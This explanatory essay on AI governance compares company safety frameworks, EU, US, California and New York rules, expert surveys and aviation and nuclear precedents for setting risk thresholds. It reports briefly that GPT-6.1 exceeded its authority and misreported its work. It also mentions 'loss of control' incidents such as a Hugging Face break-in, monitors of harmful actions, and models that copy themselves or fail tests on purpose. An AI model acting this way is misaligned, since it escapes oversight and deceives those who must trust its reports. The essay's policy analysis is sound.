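OpenAI requires new monitoring for reinforcement learning on all of its most capable models. The monitoring aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It takes about 20% more computing, so a training run that used to take five weeks would take six on the same machines. The requirement is a clearer commitment than "sufficiently minimise", because someone with access can check whether the monitor was running.

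Confidence in "additional safeguards" is much harder to check. The sentence doesn't specify the safeguards or the level of confidence required, and the company that had to feel confident also wanted to resume training.

### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study from the non-profit SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks to estimate how much each one commits its company to. It used 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

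A company that matched the best commitment any company has already made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best of every company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment: safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

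Governance has the widest gap. Companies can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without a scientific breakthrough, yet only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

The last row is the most relevant to acceptance thresholds. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most frameworks also say that the company "may consider" major steps such as a pause, and do not make clear who has the final say or a veto.

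The scores rate written frameworks, which a company may ignore or exceed in practice. SaferAI also took its ideal from a risk management framework that some of its own staff had proposed, so another team might weight the criteria differently. The 34% is for Anthropic's old policy. The February rewrite removed the promise to pause but added regular Risk Reports, and it isn't obvious whether the score would rise or fall.

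A low score therefore suggests that nobody outside the company could predict from the framework alone which test result would stop a release, but it is poor evidence that the company is dangerous.

### Europe lets providers write the criteria

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. A company can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show another way that they meet them.

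The Code's chapter on safety and security requires each provider to write its own criteria for accepting risk. For dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the provider defines measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The provider must then explain and justify how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable under its own criteria.

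The provider also has to leave a safety margin for the limits of its tests and safeguards. This margin makes the threshold stricter, whereas the one in Europe's emissions rules lets cars exceed the limit on the road. But the Code doesn't set its size. One provider could refuse to release a model that raises a novice's chance of making a weapon by two percentage points, while another releases a model that raises it by ten, and both could be following the Code if each justifies its choice.

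The Code is stricter about how providers test. Its appendix on model evaluations calls for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, using the terms much as methodologists do. A provider can support internal validity with large enough samples, adequate statistical power and proof that the test questions weren't in the training data. It can support external validity by recording how the test environment differs from the real world. Reproducibility means that someone else could repeat the evaluation and get the same result.

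European rules address both internal and external validity, but they don't specify how much of one a provider may trade for the other. A developer that replays real conversations and one that runs a tightly controlled benchmark could each claim to comply, provided they describe the weaknesses of their method. This flexibility seems sensible while the methods are changing so fast. Recording how a test differs from real use is also useful, because a regulator could then ask, for example, why a test of an AI agent handling refunds included no angry customers.

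Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and information, and evaluate a model itself if the documents aren't enough or if it suspects a systemic risk. It can ask a provider to comply, to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

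These are serious powers, but they work mostly after release. Providers send the AI Office a report on each new model, usually by the time it goes on sale, and don't have to wait for a reply. A recall can do little about copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The AI Office's less visible advantage may be that it can compare every signatory's criteria and ask the company with the loosest limit to justify it.

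### Washington asks and does not license

In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the federal government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. A classified benchmark determines which models are covered. The order doesn't require developers to get a government licence before releasing a model.

If the benchmark is secret, developers can't easily train a model to do well, or badly, on its questions, but independent researchers can't check whether it measures what the government thinks it does. The benchmark is also used only to identify which models deserve a closer look, not to define what result would be good enough.

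Thirty days is long enough for benchmarks and a fair amount of red-teaming, but too short for an eight-week trial like Active Site's. Under the scheme, the government can therefore learn what a model can do, but little about how much it helps a beginner in a laboratory.

Some developers wanted this kind of scrutiny. In August, OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test Astra's hacking abilities before deployment, and would give them guidance on doing so safely. An agency that finds a problem can warn the company and perhaps embarrass it, but the voluntary scheme gives the agency no power to forbid the release.

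The White House added another voluntary agreement on 29 September. President Trump signed it with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Executives from Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting, but neither company signed, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

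The one-page accord asks each company to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole system. Trump called it "morally binding". No court can enforce it, though the text allows for its measures to become law later.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no government auditor and no common testing method. The companies will work out standards among themselves. The accord also addresses whether controls work as intended, not whether the intended level of risk is low enough. An auditor could confirm that a company's monitor catches 90% of harmful actions, as planned, and have no standard for objecting that 90% is too low.

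### States enforce what the companies write

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the first American law to require frontier safety frameworks from the largest developers. They must publish a framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The framework must cover models a company uses internally as well as those it releases.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition sets how severe the harm has to be, but the developer still chooses all of the tests and decides what likelihood of such harm would require it to stop.

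A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation more than a million times that amount, so bad publicity or a long court case would probably hurt it more than a fine.

Fining companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. A commitment such as "we will consider a pause where appropriate" is nearly impossible to violate. The larger developers have instead split their commitments between two documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework describes the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework and calls its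 Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Separate documents make sense because the laws use their own definitions and change on their own schedule, but a company's most ambitious promises may be in the document that the state can't enforce.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have given the state a say in what risk was acceptable. The version the governor agreed to sign that December requires disclosure instead, as California does. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The act is due to take effect in January 2027.

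States can also go to court after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, describing the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A ruling against OpenAI could push every developer towards stricter limits, but it would come long after the decisions in question.

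### Are releases held back on unspecified criteria?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, claims that releases are being held back on unspecified criteria. News reports support part of this.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 in September. Each company made the decision itself and gave a reason. The reports on GPT-6.1 don't describe a government agency asking for the delay. NPR attributes it to concerns that OpenAI's own researchers had raised, though it adds that AI executives were due to meet Trump the next day and that the industry was under new pressure to take responsibility for misuse. The clearest case of government intervention is Mythos 5, which Anthropic temporarily withdrew because of export controls, a kind of law that exists for other purposes.

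The criteria were only partly "unspecified." Jain's complaint that GPT-6.1 exceeded its authority and misreported its work is easy to understand, but OpenAI did not say how it had measured these faults or how many would have been acceptable.

Companies can reasonably keep their test questions private, because a published test soon ends up in training data. That reason doesn't apply to the pass mark. OpenAI could have said that it ran 5,000 sessions, that the model exceeded its authority in a certain share of them, and that this share was above its limit, without revealing any questions. Readers could then have compared GPT-6.2 with the same limit.

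The complaint also applies to released models. A decision made on vague grounds may deprive people of a useful product for two months if the model is delayed, or expose them to a risk that nobody has told them about if it is released. Outsiders need the same missing numbers to judge either decision.

The table sets out who holds each part of the decision as of December 2026.

| | Who chooses the test | Who sets the limit | Who can stop a release |
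|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own staff | The company, with board approval for changes to the policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the trust if the case relies heavily on marginal risk |
| OpenAI | Its own staff | The company | Its leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a board committee |
| Google DeepMind | Its own staff | The company | An internal governance body |
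| EU | The provider, within the Code's standards if it has signed; the AI Office can run its own evaluation | The provider, which has to justify its criteria | The provider before release; the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model afterwards |
| US federal government | The government for the classified benchmark; the developer for its own release tests | The developer | The developer; the June order gives the government no veto |
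| California and New York | The developer | The developer, within the law's definition of catastrophic harm | The developer; the state can seek penalties afterwards |

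## Who should set the threshold?

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists questions that British MPs might ask the four companies in October. One is whether AI companies should decide for themselves if their models are powerful enough to need independent safety testing. They mostly do now, and they also decide what result is good enough. Regulators, outside evaluators or the public could take over some or all of that decision.

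Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts who should set thresholds. They ran the survey in the autumn of 2024 for a white paper from Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Of the 379 people they invited, 166 took part, and about 127 answered this question. Participants scored each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree):

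| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The experts firmly opposed leaving the decision to companies, but only mildly opposed leaving it to governments. The panel's high score is less informative than it looks, because the statement doesn't specify who decides when panel members disagree. Most of the people invited also belonged to the OECD's own network of AI experts, where a government would look for panel members.

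### Developers know the most and gain the most

The people who trained a model know it best. They can examine its internal activity, search users' conversations and withdraw the model within hours. They can also hold a model back for faults that no law mentions, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. According to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*, Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI vice-president, cited that decision to MPs as proof that the company takes safety seriously.

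He said the model "didn't refuse enough", whereas OpenAI's head of safety systems had earlier complained that the model exceeded its authority and misreported its work. Both accounts may be true, but the MPs had no published limit to check either against.

Developers also have a reason to choose a loose limit, because they profit from a release and pay for only part of the harm. Under the rule that divides benefit by harm, a benefit of 10 per use and a harm of 1,000 per failure give a limit of 1%. A company that collected the whole benefit but expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm would set the limit at 10%, even if it interpreted the test results correctly.

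If a company bore only a tenth of the harm and also collected only a tenth of the benefit, the two distortions would cancel out. They are least likely to do so in a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay for harm that exceeds its own value.

The surveyed experts shared this worry. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set scored 1.54, the second-highest of 98 statements. The experts also agreed that companies may downplay risks to stay under a limit (1.44).

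Defenders of the developers can argue that liability would correct the incentive, since a company that has to pay for the harm will set a stricter limit. This is a good argument for moderate harms that victims can trace, such as wrong refunds, and regulators might reasonably leave those limits to the companies. Liability is much less effective against an epidemic, or against a fraud that nobody can connect to a particular model, and it comes too late for anyone who has already been killed.

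### Regulators answer to the public but need staff and access

Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". Voters can remove a government that tolerates too much risk, or one that blocks too many useful products. A regulator can also hold every company to the same limit, while a careful developer can't impose its limit on a careless rival.

Regulators are currently badly equipped to set the threshold. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complains in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that British regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block them. The UK's AI Security Institute does test models early, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute can't compel companies to share their models and pays less than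 the private sector. It has still recruited good people and found dozens of vulnerabilities.

Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Five laboratory trials like Active Site's, at $1.9 million each, would use up nearly all of the American budget for a year.

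A regulator's lack of access and money is easier to fix than a company's profit motive. A legislature can require companies to give the regulator access, and it can fund the regulator itself or make the industry pay. Nuclear regulators in Britain and the United States recover most of their costs by charging the companies they regulate.

A harder problem is that governments have their own interests. President Trump, who has made winning the AI race with China a national priority, wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. When Europe set on-road emissions limits for diesel cars, representatives of accountable governments negotiated higher limits.

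People who run public bodies can have conflicts of interest too. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) is a letter to the minister for AI from Chi Onwurah, who chairs another committee of MPs. She objects that Matt Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, and intended to keep both posts. ARIA doesn't regulate AI, but a regulator that hires from the same small group of experts will face similar conflicts.

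A public limit may be no stricter than a private one, but people can see it, compare it with other limits and campaign to change it.

### Evaluators depend on the companies they check

Outside evaluators don't earn revenue from a release, and many know more than the developer about a particular area of risk, such as biology. The six companies that signed Trump's accord in September have promised to use them, but interviews in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* suggest that independence is hard to achieve.

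Companies control how much time evaluators get. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, agreed with OpenAI to evaluate Astra in five business days before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up with four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

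Evaluators can also have financial and personal ties to the companies they evaluate. In September, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like an employee's. Under a separate business arrangement, Accenture promotes Anthropic's products to other companies. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free use of their models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at those companies.

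Robin Bloomfield, a safety engineer who has worked in the nuclear industry, thinks some overlap is unavoidable because anyone with the right expertise will have met the other experts. That is probably true in a field of a few dozen organisations, and it is a good reason to tolerate old friendships. But it does little to justify letting a company choose an evaluator that also sells the company's products.

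Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. A regulator could go further by assigning the evaluator and paying it with a fee collected from the whole industry. The developer would then have no influence over whether the evaluator got its next contract.

Even a fully independent evaluator would have no special authority to decide how much harm is tolerable. A biologist can estimate that a model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon by two percentage points, but can't determine from biology whether that increase is too large.

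### What to ask the public

The public includes people who never use a model but could be harmed by it. Koessler and colleagues note that the consent of those affected is one reason other fields accept a risk. Some rules also account for more than the number of deaths. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits where the people at risk are in schools, hospitals or prisons.

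However, technical limits are hard to put to a public vote. Experts in the survey gave public input an average score of 0.66, the lowest of the six groups they considered, compared with 1.43 for academic and research institutions. Some doubted that people without technical knowledge could contribute much. Schuett and colleagues also ran an open online consultation with 45 participants, at least three of whom had taken the expert survey.

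Opinion polls reach more people but tend to ask vaguer questions. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly while 2% think it is advancing too slowly. A legislator can learn from this that voters want more caution, but not how much. For example, the polls don't show whether someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly would accept a one-in-a-million chance of disaster each year.

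Doubts about the public's technical knowledge apply mainly to questions the public shouldn't be asked, such as whether a chatbot's failure rate should be 0.1% or 0.01%. Most experts can't answer that either. But people can say whether they would accept a model that speeds up medical research if it caused as many deaths each year as house fires do. A randomly chosen panel could spend several weekends questioning specialists before answering.

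This would be far too slow to do for every release, but it only has to happen once every few years, because the tolerable level of harm doesn't change with each new model. Deciding which public to ask would be harder, since a model released in California can harm people in Kenya.

### How aviation and nuclear power got their numbers

Regulators in other industries have already turned a tolerable level of harm into a number. Guidance from American aviation regulators explains how they arrived at their limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible faults that could destroy it, and divided the allowance equally:

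1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The record supplied the first two fractions. The third was a convenient assumption, and "no worse than before" was a value judgement.

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a safety goal by comparing reactors with other dangers. For people living near a reactor, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their total risk of dying from other accidents. The commission first consulted the public on its draft goals, which shows that ordinary people can take part in setting a technical limit.

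In Britain, the inspector at a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that the safety regulator publish the level of risk it considered tolerable. The regulator did so in 1988, setting the limit for workers at a one in 1,000 chance of death per year, roughly the risk in the most dangerous ordinary jobs, and the limit for the public at one in 10,000.

AI has no comparable failure record, which is a common objection to borrowing these methods. It does rule out aviation's calculation, since nobody has decades of data on serious AI accidents or a list of 100 faults to divide them among. The nuclear method is much less affected, because it uses figures on the other risks in people's lives rather than on reactor accidents. If a country has 200,000 accidental deaths a year, a similar rule would allow AI to cause about 200. People could debate whether that is far too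 many or too few without an accident record.

The missing record matters much more for checking whether a model meets the limit. Testing directly that an aircraft fails no more than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, so engineers combine the known failure rates of separate parts instead. If each of two independent systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers can't do this calculation for a language model because it has no parts with known failure rates.

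Even for ordinary software, aviation regulators accept that nobody can count the errors left in a program, so they require a stricter development process the more damage an error could do. An AI regulator could set a numerical limit on harm and likewise judge compliance partly by how the developer built and tested the model.

This may explain an apparent contradiction in the survey. The experts agreed, on average, that risk thresholds could draw on those of other industries (0.61), and also that such thresholds may not apply to AI (0.82). These views are consistent if the experts meant that another industry's limit could work for AI but its way of proving compliance could not. The survey didn't ask whether they meant this.

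### Britain's proposal to divide the decision

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) proposes dividing the decision among different bodies. It lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, beginning with the lack of any definition of acceptable harm or risk thresholds. The MPs conclude that decisions about what risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

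The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the committee's proposal. Ministers would set the limits, and the AI Security Institute would give them technical evidence. A new regulator, separate from the institute, would enforce the limits. It could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. Developers of high-risk systems would have to give evaluators meaningful access, and a material change to a system would trigger a new assessment.

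The power to stop training matters because a regulator that could act only at launch would have been too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a single AI regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules. One body would probably act faster, and the public would know whom to blame. But the same officials would set the threshold, interpret it and judge whether a company had met it, much as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does internally. Dividing these tasks makes it harder for anyone to quietly change the threshold to suit a result.

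Britain could enforce such limits only on companies within its jurisdiction. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms develop most advanced models. A British regulator could stop a company from selling a model in Britain but not from training it in California, and it would struggle to stop people from downloading open weights. The government has also shown little interest in emergency powers. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that it had rejected a "kill switch" for AI models, which the article argues would work only with international agreement.

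The prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to get an international agreement on AI at the G20 summit in November 2027. One of his four aims is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Anthropic's chief executive has also proposed laws on risk assessment, auditing and independent evaluators, IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports. Politicians and companies seem to be converging on outside checks. As reported, though, neither set of proposals settles who decides how much risk is too much, and if experts check a company against its own limit, the company still makes the main decision.

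### The evidence standard also distributes risk

A simpler version of the British plan would have a public body set the tolerable risk and specialists set the evidence standard, leaving the developer out of both decisions. Each group would then handle what it is qualified to judge, but specialists who choose how much evidence to require also decide who bears the consequences of mistakes.

Suppose ministers rule that a model may give harmful help in at most one use in 1,000, and leave specialists to decide how much proof to demand. The specialists choose a test that a model must complete without a single failure. The table shows how often two models would pass, if the trials are independent and resemble real use:

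| Confidence required | Trials without a failure | Chance of passing for a model that fails half as often as the limit | Chance of passing for a model that fails twice as often as the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,609 | 45% | 4% |
| 95% | 2,995 | 22% | 0.25% |
| 99% | 4,603 | 10% | 0.01% |

The official limit is the same in every row. But if the specialists choose 80% instead of 99%, the dangerous model is about 400 times as likely to pass. If they choose 99%, they will reject the acceptable model nine times out of ten, which hurts its users and developer. Specialists with ties to the industry could therefore undo much of a strict limit by choosing a lower percentage, even though the official limit stays the same.

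Ministers could prevent this by limiting how often each mistake may happen. They might require that a model failing twice as often as the limit pass no more than 1% of the time, and that one failing half as often as the limit pass at least 80% of the time. Specialists could then work out that about 5,900 trials, with up to four failures allowed, would satisfy both conditions. The test would take longer, and ministers could decide who pays for it.

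But a minister cannot settle every such choice. Specialists would still decide whether a doubtful reply counts as harmful and which requests represent real use, and either choice can matter more than the confidence level. As Douglas argued about the slides of rat livers, such judgements shape the evidence before it reaches an official. So even if the law divided the work carefully, specialists would still make part of the decision about risk.

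The best protection is probably to make whoever sets the threshold publish the choices that could have changed the verdict, and to let other people contest those choices. The British MPs say that the public, Parliament and companies are entitled to know what right of challenge exists. The details of that right, such as who can use it, would matter. Europe's highest court dismissed Paris's case against the emissions limits because the city lacked standing.

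The division also works poorly when nobody can estimate the risk. On average, the experts in the survey were neutral about automatically blocking any model that exceeds a risk threshold (0.00), mainly because current estimates are unreliable. They were more willing to pause development when a model crosses a "red line" (0.93), meaning an ability that is unacceptable regardless of safeguards.

A public body could set a red line without specifying any probabilities, for instance by forbidding models that can copy themselves to other computers without human approval. Specialists would still have to decide what evidence shows that a model lacks this ability. If they accepted a few failed attempts as sufficient evidence, the public would bear the risk that the model could have succeeded with a larger budget or had failed on purpose.
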